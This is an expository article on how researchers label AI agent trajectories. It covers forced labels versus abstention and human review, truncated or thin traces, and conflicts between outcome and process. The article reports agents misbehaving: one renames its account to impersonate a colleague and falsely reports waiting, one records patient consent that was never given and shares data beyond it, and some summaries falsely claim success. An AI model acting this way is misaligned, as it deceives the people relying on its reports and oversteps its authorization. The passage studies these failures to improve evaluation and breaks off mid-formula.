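# Sending ambiguous agent trajectories to human review instead of forcing a label

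## Agent trajectories, their labels, and the option to withhold one

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in steps, using tools such as a web browser or a file system, without a person directing each step. The record of one run is called a trajectory, or trace. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) defines a web agent's trajectory as a sequence that alternates between what the browser displayed and the agent's reasoning and action, ending with the final page. *OpenClawBench* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a dataset of 31,264 runs by agents built on the OpenClaw framework, similarly divides each run into steps that contain the agent's thinking, its action and the feedback that followed.

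Researchers read agent trajectories to decide whether a run went wrong, how, and at which step. When a trajectory does not support an answer, some labelling schemes still make the labeller choose a label, and others let the labeller withhold one.

### Six steps and three questions

The following run is invented. An office assistant has access to a company's shared folder.

1. A user asks the agent to add up the sales team's travel costs for March and save the total in a file called march_total.txt.
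2. The agent lists the folder and finds two spreadsheets, travel_march and travel_march_revised.
3. The agent tries to open the revised spreadsheet. The tool returns an error, because a colleague has locked the file.
4. The agent writes in its reasoning that the older version is probably close enough, and opens that one.
5. The agent adds up the entries and writes 4,310 euros to march_total.txt.
6. The agent replies that the total is 4,310 euros. The reply does not mention the error or the second spreadsheet.

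Suppose the revision only corrected the spelling of a hotel, so that both spreadsheets add up to 4,310. An automatic check compares the saved number with the right one and returns a pass. This verdict is the oracle outcome. Process evidence is what the steps show about how the agent worked. Here, they show that the agent passed over an error and never checked a guess. The outcome and the process evidence can conflict in either direction. *CUARewardBench* (2025), a test set for models that judge computer-using agents, has labels for bad actions inside successful runs and for good actions inside failed ones.

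A labeller might have to decide whether this run failed, what type of failure it was, and where the failure started. The run did not fail by the oracle outcome, but it arguably did by the process evidence. Liu and colleagues list five types of failure: overcommitting after meeting a capability gap, writing before resolving an ambiguity, committing on weak evidence, writing to an external file too early, and ignoring an error while moving on to riskier actions. A fixed list like this is called a closed label set, and the invented run could fit at least two of its types. The step where the failure started is the onset, which OpenClawBench defines as the earliest harmful step. One reader will choose step 4, where the agent settled for the older file, and another will choose step 5, where the guess first reached a document that other people use.

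Under a forced choice, the labeller must pick exactly one option. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this with a response set, where the labeller selects every option that seems reasonable. A labeller who gives no label abstains, and coverage is the share of cases that receive a label.

Labels also differ in who produces them. Gold labels come from human annotators and serve as the reference. Careful reading is slow, so large datasets rely on silver labels, which a model produces under a written protocol. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026), each expert needed about 31 minutes per run, and runs averaged 33 steps. For OpenClawBench, two people independently labelled 300 runs, and the silver verdict on whether a run was anomalous matched the final human verdict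 in 280 of them. But only 25 of the 300 runs were anomalous, so a labeller who called every run normal would have matched 275.

### Four reasons to call a run unclear

Small changes to the invented run produce four different kinds of doubt, and a human reader can help with some more than others.

*The run never reached a result.* If the file server goes down at step 4, the record ends there. The automatic check finds no march_total.txt and returns a fail, although the agent may have done nothing wrong. A person can usually establish what stopped the run, but not how the agent would have finished it. *BLINDSPOT* (Asif, Amiri and colleagues, 2026) gives such runs their own outcome, "Indeterminate", which describes the run, not the judge's confidence.

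*The evidence is missing from the record.* Now suppose the run finishes, but the revised spreadsheet had a different total, so the check fails. Suppose also that the log kept only the name of each tool and whether the call succeeded. A reader can see that the number is wrong, but not whether the agent opened the older file or opened the revised one and added incorrectly. Zhu and Pu (2026) built this situation on purpose in *TelemetrySuffBench*. In 108 pairs of otherwise matching runs, they planted a wrong reference at one of two places, then hid the field that held the agent's decision, which made the two records in each pair identical byte for byte. Any answer that names a single origin is then a guess, even when it happens to be right, and a human expert with the same record is no better off than a model.

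Closer reading cannot settle a case in which the record is too thin, but more data can. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), a benchmark for tracing failures in systems of several cooperating agents, found that full traces improved the accuracy of attribution by up to 76% compared with traces that hold only the agents' outputs. Whether a reviewer can resolve such a case therefore depends largely on whether someone kept the full log.

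*The evidence is complete but supports two labels.* In the original six steps, for example, nothing is missing, yet two careful readers can still disagree about the type and the onset. Three experts in the study by In and colleagues had the complete record of 289 failed runs and marked every step they thought had induced the failure. Of the steps that at least one expert marked, all three marked 16.2%, exactly two marked 27.8%, and only one marked 56.1%. Some of this disagreement comes from differing ideas of what the agents should have done. For example, one analyst expects a web search first, while another finds it acceptable to start with code. Some of it is presumably carelessness, and a raw disagreement rate does not distinguish carelessness from a difference of view.

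A person can settle some of these cases if the instructions improve. *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes ambiguous instructions, which permit several interpretations, from vague ones, which do not say where to draw the line. "Mark the step where the failure starts" is ambiguous because it could mean step 4 or step 5. Defining the start as the first change to a file would make it step 5. "Mark the run if the evidence was weak" is vague, which is harder to fix. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) makes the same point about models that apply written rubrics, where a detailed rubric addresses ambiguity but does not always remove vagueness.

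*The behaviour fits no label in the set.* Suppose the agent opens the revised spreadsheet without trouble and saves the right total, but also opens a salary file and mentions a colleague's earnings in its reply. A human reader sees the fault immediately and can describe it in a sentence, but none of the five OpenClawBench types covers disclosing private information. Whoever maintains the label set should decide how to handle the case. Liu and colleagues derived their five types by inspecting their own corpus and merging overlapping patterns. This method is sensible, but it ties the list to what those agents did on those tasks.

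### Force, drop, record or review

Forcing a label is common in research on where failures begin. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) uses three benchmarks with a total of 2,586 trajectories, each labeled with exactly one decisive error step and one responsible agent. AgentRewardBench also settles on a single label, but its annotators discussed their disagreements until they could agree on a clear one.

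Forcing a label loses information. Suppose ten people read the invented run and must answer "yes" or "no" to whether it went wrong. Three think only "yes" is defensible, three think only "no" is, and four could defend either. The majority label is "yes" by seven to three if those four choose "yes", and "no" by the same margin if they choose "no", even though nobody's view of the run differs between the two cases. Guerdan and colleagues (2025) write the general case as O = F(Eθ), where θ is the distribution of answer sets that raters would consistently endorse, E accounts for their slips of attention, F describes how they pick one option when several seem reasonable, and O is the distribution the researcher sees. Without some knowledge of E and F, the researcher cannot work back from O to θ.

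Their experiment suggests that the loss matters in practice. When five commercial models rated the toxicity of comments, the usual validation procedure selected a judge that performed 34% worse than the one their procedure selected. Judging toxicity is more subjective than judging a case like the locked spreadsheet, so the size of the effect may differ for trajectories. When ties break towards "failed", more runs carry a failure label than the evidence supports, which is called label inflation.

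**Dropping the case** keeps the remaining labels clean. To build *OSReward*, a benchmark for models that judge computer-using agents, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026) filtered out runs spoiled by network failures, frozen programs or persistent anti-bot blocks, so that a FAIL means the agent failed. Annotators labelled the remaining 1,128 runs, and the team later discarded 109 of them "rather than force a label", leaving about 90% of the annotated pool. They publish the count at each stage, so readers can see how many runs were removed.

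Researchers who reuse a dataset can also drop its uncertain cases later. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) reuses the AgentRewardBench labels to compare automatic judges and excludes those marked "unsure", which leaves 292 trajectories. Lù and colleagues describe their annotations as binary, with three for each of 1,302 runs, but the data evidently also recorded some doubt.

**Recording the doubt in the label** can take several forms. The simplest is a "Maybe" option beside "Yes" and "No". Another is the consensus rate that In and colleagues give each step, which is the fraction of experts who marked it. *AgentAuditor* (Luo, Dai and colleagues, 2025) labels agent runs as safe or unsafe and flags borderline cases. It then relabels the flagged runs under a strict standard and again under a lenient one, which yields two versions of the same 1,476 records.

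The judges rank differently on the two versions. Measured by F1, a score that balances missed cases against false alarms, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 87.3 on the strict version and GPT-4.1 gets 78.8. On the lenient version, GPT-4.1 leads with 86.9 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet falls to 74.9. The borderline cases alone determined which judge scored higher, and forcing one label per run would have hidden that.

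**Sending the case to review** postpones the decision and gives it to someone with more time, more expertise or more of the record. Settling the case is called adjudication. In OSReward, three annotators independently read each of the 1,128 runs and disagreed on 282. Two senior reviewers then examined each disputed run together and reached a verdict by discussion, without a majority vote. A review tier also keeps the unresolved runs as a group, with the reason for each. OpenClawBench has a review tier for cases such as those with ambiguous evidence or no matching failure type.

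A single project may combine these treatments, and the same label can then mean different things within it. OSReward's human labels leave out runs that a website persistently blocked, but its instructions tell the model judges to mark such runs as FAIL, even if the agent behaved sensibly. This hardly matters inside the benchmark, because the filter has already removed those runs and the judges invoke the rule in only 0.6% of their errors. But anyone who applies the same instructions to unfiltered runs will count website blocks as agent failures.

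### What the labels are for

No single treatment suits every purpose, because people use the labels in at least four ways.

A *failure rate* is a fraction, so its value depends on whether unclear runs count as failures, count only in the denominator, or are left out. Anyone comparing two agents needs to know which rule applies, especially if one agent produces more unclear runs than the other.

In training, a missing label does less harm than a wrong one. One common method trains a model further on runs that a judge has called successful. Lù and colleagues score judges mainly on precision because a failed run in the training data does harm, while leaving out a good run only makes the set smaller. OpenClawBench likewise releases for training only the labels that its model assigned with high confidence. The drawback is that a detector trained on such data gets few borderline examples before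 it is put to use.

In *debugging*, a developer wants to know what to fix, so two plausible starting points are more useful than an arbitrary choice between them. For this purpose, In and colleagues rank the steps by consensus rate. In the invented run, a developer could repair both the handling of locked files at step 4 and the unchecked write at step 5.

Testing a judge or a detector requires reference labels on held-out data, meaning cases not used in training or design. The usual score is the probability that the model's answer matches the gold label. Guerdan and colleagues argued in 2024 that where several answers are valid, the score should be the probability that the model's answer is one of them. In their simulation, the usual score underestimated true performance, and the gap grew with the share of items that had more than one valid answer. Removing those items from the test would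 close the gap but also remove much of the test's difficulty. Sun and colleagues built a difficult subset of 284 runs, mostly ones on which their annotators had disagreed. On that subset, 27 model judges averaged 52% accuracy, and the best scored below 70%.

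## Traces that are cut off, crashed or partly unread

A labeller may lack the evidence to choose a label, for one of three reasons. The run may have stopped early because a tool was down, a program crashed or the agent reached its step limit. The run may have finished but left a damaged record, with empty fields or a log that the software cannot parse. Or the record may be intact, but the labeller saw only part of it.

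The remedy depends on why the trajectory is incomplete. An interrupted run needs a rerun, because its log can't include steps the agent never took. If the record is damaged, someone should extract it again from the raw files. If the judge saw only part of the record, the judge should read the rest.

A human reviewer who receives the same clipped text as the model judge can guess more carefully, or say that the text is not enough to decide the label, but cannot recover what is missing. Review makes up for lost evidence only when the reviewer gets something the first labeller did not have, such as a server log, the full tool response or the final contents of a folder.

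### Runs that stop early

Asif and colleagues illustrate their "Indeterminate" outcome with an agent that has to share an approved report with a permitted recipient. The agent finds the right file and calls the sharing tool, but the service is down and keeps returning an error, so the file's sharing settings never change. None of the benchmark's other four outcomes fits this run. The agent did not complete the task, so the run is not a safe completion. It broke no rule, which rules out an unsafe completion, and it refused nothing, which rules out both "correct refusal" and "over-refusal".

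This scheme separates a judge's doubt from technical failure. When model judges disagree about a finished run, or report low confidence, the run goes to further adjudication and may still receive any of the five outcomes. If doubtful cases counted as Indeterminate, the Indeterminate rate would rise whenever the judges got worse, even if every tool worked. Asif and colleagues therefore check first whether the necessary actions could execute at all, and their human-review form has separate fields for technical failure and the reviewer's confidence.

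Across the 13 models tested, between 2% and 5% of each model's runs were Indeterminate. The rate rose with the number of unsafe completions, from 2% for the four models with the fewest to 5% for the two with the most. All 13 worked with the same scenarios and tools, so random outages should have affected them about equally. Some execution failures therefore probably depend on the agent. For instance, weaker models may send more malformed requests.

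About a fifth of the trajectories in the benchmark's dataset are Indeterminate, presumably because the team balanced the dataset by outcome. It has somewhat more than 2,500 trajectories, with over 500 for each of the five outcomes. The 2% to 5% figure is therefore a better guide to how often runs break.

A trace that ends early or without a result can still show why the agent failed. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent was logged into the company chat as an administrator, and it renamed its own account "Alex Turner". It then sent the question to a different colleague and reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply, until the run ended with nothing done. The trace shows what went wrong even though it doesn't show what the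 agent would have done with the code.

The opposite mistake is to treat a cut-off as proof that the agent failed. *PrefixGuard* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by defining an "unresolved exit" as one where the agent submits, gives up or hands over its work with a specific problem still open. Automatic truncation and a score of zero are not enough for the label. This seems the right rule for a review tier too. A truncated run belongs there if the truncation removed evidence needed to label it, and otherwise the labeller can go ahead.

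Some teams remove interrupted runs before anyone labels them. In *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success*, Yeh, Zhu and colleagues (2026) collected 100 failed runs of a tool-using agent and dropped 12 in which the agent's behaviour had not caused the failure. The main cause was a search service that timed out on every query. They kept runs in which the agent mishandled an error returned by a tool, marking the mishandling as a step that contributed to the failure. Under that rule, the invented run with the locked spreadsheet would stay in the data, because the agent could have reported the error and did not.

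If the service is working again, rerunning an interrupted case is better than deleting it, but the rerun produces a new trajectory and not the rest of the old one. Agents vary considerably from run to run. When Asif and colleagues repeated the same combinations of scenario and attack, GPT-4o did something unsafe in 23% of the combinations on a single run and in 42% at least once in five runs. A team that reruns interrupted cases should decide beforehand which errors in the log justify a rerun and keep whatever result the rerun gives, because rerunning until the agent passes would make it look better than it is.

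### The crashes in Who&When

Who&When, a public corpus of 184 failed runs by teams of agents, contains the clearest case of a forced label hiding a broken run. People labelled each run with one responsible agent and one decisive step, the step whose correction would have avoided the failure. The 58 "hand-crafted" runs use Magentic-One, a team in which an orchestrator directs a web surfer, a file surfer, a coder and a terminal agent. For the other 126 runs, which are "algorithm-generated", a manager agent assembled a team for each task.

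While annotating the Magentic-One runs for another purpose, Wang and colleagues repeatedly saw runs end the same way. The orchestrator called its language model to update a progress ledger, but the model provider's content filter rejected the call with an HTTP 400 (bad request) error, which ended the loop. The harness, the software that runs the agents and calls their tools, then printed a "FINAL ANSWER" that no agent had produced.

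To count these endings, they ran a deterministic text scan for the crash over the raw logs of all 184 runs. The scan requires no judgement from an annotator or model, so anyone with the same files and script will get the same count. The rest of their study, however, relies on labels from a language model, and they do not report how well those labels agree with human annotators. The scan found the crash in 26 of the 58 hand-crafted runs (45%) and in none of the other 126. In 25 of the 26, the harness supplied the final answer.

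The corpus labels the orchestrator as the agent at fault in 4 of those 25 runs and another agent, mostly the web surfer, in the other 21. The crash occurred on a call by the orchestrator, so those 21 labels name an agent that had no part in it. Some of the 21 may still be right, because the web surfer may have made a real mistake earlier. In 8 of the runs that Wang and colleagues annotated in full, they recorded a harness fault as a second cause, independent of the first. The 4 labels that name the orchestrator may also be wrong, since the provider's filter rejected the call.

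The crash casts doubt on the "decisive step" label, which implies that the run would have succeeded if the web surfer had acted correctly at that point. The filter might have stopped the run anyway, and only a rerun could show whether it would have. The labellers' form had no option for expressing this. A simple text search of the raw log could find the evidence, but a second reviewer using the same form would still have had to choose among the same agents.

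This affects every method tested on these runs. A program that learned to attribute failures to the web surfer would score well on many of the crashed runs, even if it could not diagnose them. Wang and colleagues recommend that benchmarks mark such runs and that evaluations report them separately from agent errors. After a pilot on 20 runs, they added a field to their own annotation form that records whether an error at the model provider ended the run and whether the harness wrote the final answer. Leaving out the crashed runs would shrink the hand-crafted set from 58 runs to 32.

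A team can clean its own data and still bring in crashed runs from another dataset. Yeh and colleagues removed the search timeouts from their own runs, but they also tested their method on all 184 runs of Who&When, including the 26 that crashed.

### Records too thin to judge

Huang and colleagues built a monitor that warns of failure while an agent is still working. To describe the failures in their test data, they had AI agents review 500 failed runs, 125 from each of four benchmarks. The reviewers looked for five named processes, such as repeating a repair that does not work or ignoring explicit feedback, and could assign more than one to a run. Each label required a concrete link between an action and the feedback on it. The reviewers found at least one named process in 224 runs and found only other visible problems in 129. They marked the remaining 147 as unassessable for lack of evidence.

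The 147 are spread very unevenly. The last two columns below cover only the unresolved exit, one of the five processes, and show how its share changes when the unassessable runs are excluded from the denominator.

| Benchmark | Unassessable, of 125 | Unresolved exit, share of all 125 | Unresolved exit, share of assessable runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena (websites) | 13 | 40.8% | 45.5% |
| TerminalBench (command line) | 23 | 16.0% | 19.6% |
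| τ²-Bench (customer service) | 24 | 66.4% | 82.2% |
| SkillsBench (varied tasks) | 87 | 4.8% | 15.8% |

Unresolved exits are 8.5 times as common on WebArena as on SkillsBench as a share of all runs, but 2.9 times as common as a share of assessable runs. The ratios differ because of which runs are counted, since the agents' behaviour is the same in both calculations.

The overall share of failed runs with a named process also depends on the denominator. It is 44.8% of all runs (224 of 500) and 63.5% of those the reviewers could assess (224 of 353). The first figure measures how often the reviewers found such a process. The second estimates how common these processes are among failures in general, but it is a good estimate only if the unassessable runs resemble the rest, which is doubtful because 87 of the 147 come from a single benchmark. Without any assumption about those 147 runs, the true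 share could be anywhere from 44.8%, if none of them involved a named process, to 74.2%, if all of them did.

The large number of unassessable SkillsBench runs is probably due more to what the logs contain than to how the agents fail, though the AI reviewers' caution could also have contributed. Huang and colleagues had a separate agent re-examine 14 cases and checked all 1,128 quoted passages against the source. Checking quotations can catch invented evidence for a label, but not evidence that a reviewer overlooked in a run marked unassessable. A useful next step would be to have a person review a few dozen of the 87 SkillsBench runs, along with any files the AI reviewers did not have.

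Re-extracting a thin record can recover information lost when software converted the raw log into a tidier format, as long as someone kept the raw log. The monitor in *PrefixGuard*, for example, reads a shortened version of each step with at most eight pieces of observation, and the conversion writes NONE where a tool name is missing. If the original system never logged the tool's response, re-extraction can't recover it, and the only option is a new run with fuller logging. Zhu and Pu's paired records, which were identical once the decisive field was hidden, are an extreme case. Yeh and colleagues also excluded runs whose logs were empty.

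Damage to a trace is easier to repair if someone notices it before labelling starts. Asif and colleagues store a hash (a short fingerprint) of the environment's state before and after every step. They later replay the run and compare the new hashes with the stored ones. A mismatch shows that the replay differs from the record, and they can run this check before any judge reads the trace.

### Intact records that the judge only partly reads

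Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CatchBench*, asked eleven language models to name the decisive step in the 126 algorithm-generated runs of Who&When. They left out the hand-crafted runs because their format and length differed, which also avoided the crashes. Their main prompt showed every step of a run but cut off each step's text at 1,500 characters. This shortened 268 of the 1,099 steps, about a quarter, and affected 108 of the 126 runs, so a judge had the complete text of only 18 runs.

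The best of the eleven, GPT-5.5, named the right step in 45.2% of the runs. GPT-6 Astra, which Zhao and colleagues tested later, reached 47.6% and 50.0% in two attempts through the same service. We can't tell from these scores how many of the misses are due to the clipping because, as they point out, a record with too little information and a weak method lead to the same score.

The other two prompts clipped the text even more, but they also changed the wording of the task, so either change could explain the results. One prompt revealed the run step by step, with 1,200 characters per step, and the other narrowed down the location by halves, with 900. Under the 900-character prompt, Qwen3-32B fell from 34.9% to 12.7%, while GPT-5.5 fell only to 42.1% and Mistral-Small rose from 13.5% to 21.4%. A cleaner test would use one prompt with the cap on and off. It would also need to query each model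 more than once, because Claude Opus 5 named a different step in 9 of the 126 runs when it answered the same prompt twice.

Such a test would take little compute. According to Yeh and colleagues, runs in the full Who&When corpus average about 6,800 tokens (the word fragments that models read), and the longest has 60,000. Many current models can read that much at once. The model should therefore see the whole record first, and a person should review only the cases that remain unclear. It also helps to store, with each label, how much text the judge received. Otherwise, no one can tell whether a judge that answered "unclear" had read everything or never saw the relevant line.

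A reviewer given the full text of a very long record may still read only part of it. A text of more than 200,000 characters takes a person over two hours to read, and a tired reviewer may skim the middle. Wang and colleagues dropped seven traces over that length on the grounds that no human or model reads so much in one pass. Six of the seven came from a second corpus of only 19 traces, which left that corpus skewed towards short runs, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge.

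## When the result and the process point to different labels

Even when a labeller reads all of a complete record, the final result can suggest one label and the steps another. The assistant in the invented locked-spreadsheet example could produce any of the four combinations of good or bad result and good or bad steps.

| Result | Process | What the assistant does |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | Sound | It reports the lock, the user replies that the older file will do, and it saves the right total. |
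| Pass | Faulty | It silently uses the older file, and the total happens to be right. |
| Fail | Sound | It reports the lock and asks what to do. Nobody answers, so march_total.txt never appears. |
| Fail | Faulty | It silently uses the older file, and the total is wrong. |

A single label works when a sound run passes or a faulty run fails. The mixed cases are harder, and both occur in practice.

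*BABA-Bench* (Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney, 2026) tested agents on 47 simulated cases of patient advocacy, in which the agent arranges care by dealing with clinics, insurers and suppliers. In one case, a patient wanted a mobility scooter. Claude Opus 5 asked for permission to contact the patient's primary care office and got it. It then confirmed on the consent form that the patient had reviewed when the permission ends and how to revoke it, although it had never raised either point. Later it booked an evaluation at a wheelchair clinic and passed on the patient's date of birth and member number, citing the consent, which covered only the primary care office. Agents reached every required outcome of this case in 16 runs, so a check of the end result alone would pass all 16, but in each of them the agent put a false authorization on the consent form.

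Asif and colleagues describe a situation that can produce the opposite mix, a correct process with a failed result. A user asks an office assistant to summarize a sales report, then asks for customer-level records, claims that a manager has approved this, and finally asks it to send the data outside the company. If company policy forbids sending the data, an agent that refuses acts correctly but leaves the request undone. An automatic check that looks only for the sent file would record a failure.

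### The oracle outcome as context

In OpenClawBench, the annotating model sees the oracle outcome but may not base a failure label on it alone. Liu and colleagues require evidence from the steps that is visible in the record, supports one of the five failure types, and has some consequence for reliability, such as an unsafe action or an unsupported commitment. A later consistency check looks for labels that rest only on the outcome.

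This rule guards against treating a pass as proof that the agent worked reliably, which would clear all 16 scooter runs. It also guards against treating a fail as proof that the agent misbehaved, when the task may have been ambiguous or a tool unavailable. If the steps of a failed run show no clear fault, the guidelines allow a normal label or a referral to review.

The rule does not stop the outcome from influencing the annotator. Annotators who know that a run failed will probably look harder for faults, and they may excuse faults in a run they know passed. Knowing the outcome can also help them, since a wrong total is a reason to check which spreadsheet the agent opened. A team could measure the influence by hiding the outcome for a sample of runs and comparing the labels. Vasudevan and colleagues hid the grade from the reviewers who judged whether an agent's closing summary claimed success.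 Of the 717 summaries that clearly claimed success, 233 came from runs that had not reached all the required outcomes.

### How often a passing run has a faulty process

Of the 31,135 OpenClawBench runs that passed, 2,904 (9.33%) carry an anomaly label. Liu and colleagues call this the outcome-process gap. Among the 1,904 passing runs that they had flagged as high-risk, 1,765 (92.70%) carry the label. Among the other 29,231 passing runs, 3.9% do.

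The 92.70% reflects, at least in part, how closely the annotation followed the risk flag, so it does not independently confirm that the flag finds real faults. The risk score adds points for certain events, including 3.0 for each write made under uncertainty and 1.6 for each sign of an error. Two of the five failure types are writing before resolving an ambiguity and ignoring an error, so the score and the label partly measure the same things. The annotating model's input also included each run's risk group.

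Another result in the same work suggests a weaker link. Liu and colleagues compared risk scores with silver labels on 233 runs from a pool with equal numbers from each risk group. An anomalous run scored higher than a normal one with probability 0.756, compared with 0.5 for random scoring. The 9.33% does not depend on the flag as directly, but it also comes from a model's labels, which tend to flag more runs than human readers do.

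The corpus contains very little evidence about failed tasks with a sound process. Only 129 runs failed, and 42 of those were low-risk, an average of seven for each of the six models that powered the agents. Low-risk does not mean sound either, because the number of writes an agent makes does not establish how careful it was.

Other studies find larger gaps. Vasudevan and colleagues ran 14 models three times on each case, for 1,974 runs in total. Of the 921 runs that reached every required outcome, 254 (28%) broke at least one procedural rule. The share rose from 11% on the easiest cases to 45% on the hardest. The rule-breaking runs took more steps than the valid ones, averaging 80 compared with 56. The breaches also tended to recur. A model that lacked a required permission in one run of a case usually lacked one in at least one other run of that case.

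*Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) re-examined successful runs on τ-bench, where agents handle customer service for an airline and a retailer. A model judge checked six conditions, including whether the agent followed company policy, described it correctly and reported data accurately. Between 27% and 78% of the successes, depending on the model and the domain, were disqualified for violating at least one condition. Cao and colleagues then read all 131 disqualified airline runs by hand and confirmed about 94% to 95% of them for each model. This shows that the judge rarely disqualified an airline run by mistake, but it doesn't show how many violations the judge missed.

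The three studies used different tasks and standards, so their percentages do not show which agents are more careless, and each gap is meaningful only alongside the process standard used to measure it. For example, an airline agent that makes the right booking but misstates a rule to the customer fails Cao and colleagues' test, but might not fit any of the five OpenClawBench types.

### Five borderline patterns

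The human audit of 300 OpenClawBench runs found five patterns in which even the process verdict is unclear. Liu and colleagues say how they label three of them.

Suppose an agent correctly answers a question about a statute or a public API from memory, without using its tools. The human annotators treat this as normal. Their rule lets an agent rely on memory for stable facts, unless the task asks it to verify them, but not for facts that change often. A strict auditor would object that nothing in the record supports the answer, and that statutes do get amended. A clear advantage of the rule is that it depends on the kind of fact, not on whether the answer was right, but two annotators can still disagree about which facts are stable.

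In another pattern, the agent creates a report file with a placeholder for a missing stock ticker, then asks the user for the ticker. Liu and colleagues count the file as a real write despite the placeholder, which puts the run on the anomalous side. But a human assistant might well draft the template first and ask afterwards, and the placeholder clearly marks the gap. That objection seems right if the draft is in the user's own folder. It is weaker if another program picks up new files automatically, because the incomplete report could spread before the user replies. The labelling rule does not distinguish between these two situations.

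In some replies, the agent writes that web search is unavailable and presents what follows as suggestions, but then lists specific names, some of which do not exist. The annotators judge these replies by the names rather than the framing. This seems the most defensible of the three decisions. The agent arguably gave the user fair warning, but a general remark about search does not tell the user which names are invented.

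Liu and colleagues describe the difficulty in the remaining two patterns without stating a label. One is how much of a hedge is enough. An agent may give the user a typical registry path and say it has no Windows machine to check on. Another may note the same gap only in its private reasoning and give the path as fact. Someone who labels what the agents knew would treat them alike, while someone who labels the risk to the user would fault only the second. Someone who goes by the specifics, as with the invented names, would fault both, which seems too harsh on the first agent because its hedge covers the one claim it makes.

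In the last pattern, the agent chooses a default. For example, a user asks for compound interest without saying how often it compounds, and the agent assumes once a year and says so. This could be competent inference or a failure to resolve an ambiguity. Under the annotators' rules, the ambiguity type requires a consequential write, so an answer in the chat does not qualify. If the agent saves the figure in a file that other people use, it could still be either. One could argue that a short question to the user would have avoided the risk, or that an assistant that asks about every default is not much help.

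All five patterns need a convention because more evidence would not settle them. A reviewer who labels such runs one at a time may label similar runs differently, so it is better to write a rule and apply it to all of them. Liu and colleagues suggest that future versions could add new types, such as one for agents that commit first and ask for clarification afterwards.

### Two labels instead of review

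An obvious objection to sending mixed cases to review is that they only need two labels. The scooter runs passed on the result and failed on the process, so recording both would leave nothing to resolve.

OpenClawBench stores the outcome and process verdicts in separate fields. Its guidelines list a conflict between the two as a possible reason for review if it requires human judgement, but the table of review conditions has no entry for it. Most runs with such a conflict cannot have gone to review, because 2,904 passing runs carry an anomaly label and the review tier holds only 866 runs in total.

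BABA-Bench shows that two verdicts can work without any review. Its software checks each action as the agent takes it, including whether the agent has the necessary permission and evidence. It then reports how many runs reached the task's outcomes and how many did so without breaking a rule. Reporting both figures reveals differences that a single label would hide. Claude Opus 5 reached the outcomes most often, but it broke a rule in 36% of those runs, compared with 14% for GPT-5.6 Terra. When Vasudevan and colleagues reduced the reasoning effort of another model, Muse Spark 1.2, the share of runs that reached the outcomes fell by 8.5 percentage points, while the share that did so without breaking a rule fell by 27 points.

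The drawback is that the process verdict covers only what software can check. The 47 cases include 76 scored rules about prohibited actions and another 134 conduct rules that require a judgement about the transcript. The benchmark leaves those 134 unscored, which is partly how it avoids human review.

Adding a second label for the process does not correct a wrong result label. While reading the disqualified successes, Cao and colleagues found several flaws in τ-bench itself. Some task definitions left out legitimate ways to solve the task. Sometimes one check accepted an alternative solution while another, which compared databases, penalized any change. The simulated user also sometimes ended the conversation in the same message that confirmed an action, so the agent never carried it out and the run passed by accident. Labeling such a run "pass" and "faulty process" would preserve the wrong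 verdict. Reading runs in which the result and the process disagreed exposed these flaws, which is a good reason to send at least a sample of such runs to a person.

The need is greater when a model judges the result. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) compared model judges with human labels on 931 runs by agents that operate phones. The best judge matched the human label 90.9% of the time, so about one verdict in eleven was wrong. Pairs of human annotators agreed 88.4% of the time, but that was before they discussed their disagreements, so the judge is not necessarily more reliable than a person. If a judge passes a run that failed, and the steps show why it failed, the run will look like a success with a faulty process. Errors at this rate could therefore produce much of a gap the size of the one in OpenClawBench.

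OpenClawBench takes its outcomes from the automatic checks of an existing tool-use benchmark, not from a model judge, but these checks can also be wrong. Agents built on six open-weight models, one with only 9 billion parameters, passed 99.6% of the time. The tasks may be easy for them, or the checks may be lenient, in which case some of the 2,904 mixed cases are ordinary failures that the checks missed. The human audits covered the event descriptions and anomaly labels, but not the pass/fail results. Comparing the final results in a few dozen mixed cases with what the tasks asked for could show whether the checks are lenient.

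The other problem is that **the standard for judging the process is unsettled**. In *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), trained annotators labeled individual steps of agents that use desktop computers. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect), was 0.940 on whether a step completed a subgoal, but 0.869 on whether it made progress and 0.847 on whether the subgoal was feasible. The paper gives the example of a step that adds a function to a program but also introduces a bug, which a judge could reasonably label "progress" or "no progress".

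Those values are still high, so people with training and detailed guidelines can agree about process. The two annotators of the 300 OpenClawBench runs reached only 0.621 on whether a run was anomalous. They disagreed on 22 runs, nearly as many as the 25 that ended up with an anomaly label. The questions differ, so the values are not strictly comparable, but the meaning of "anomalous" seems less settled than that of "made progress".

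Writing down the standard helps models match human labels. When Liu and colleagues added their guide to the failure types to the prompt, GPT-5.4's F1 score against the human labels rose from 0.286 to 0.557, and MiniMax-M3's rose from 0.303 to 0.704. The human labels follow the same boundary rules, so this shows that models can apply the conventions but doesn't show that the conventions are right. Where nobody has written a standard, a process label has little basis. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that without a formal policy they would have to drop two of their six conditions, and that their method does not cover experts' unwritten norms.

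## Failures whose first wrong step cannot be located

A labeller can be certain that a run failed without knowing where the failure began. Many schemes still have labellers name a step, because developers want to know what to repair and builders of monitors want to know when to intervene. Sometimes the record doesn't show which step was the first wrong one. At other times, labellers agree on what happened but differ on what counts as the start of a failure.

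### Definitions of the start

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, defined the "decisive error" for the Who&When corpus, and later benchmarks have adopted their definition. Let Z(τ) be 1 if the run τ fails and 0 if it succeeds. Take a mistake by agent i at step t and replace it with a correct action. Leave the earlier steps alone, adjust the later ones to follow from the correction, and call the resulting run τ(i,t). The mistake is decisive if

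Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ(i,t)) = 0,

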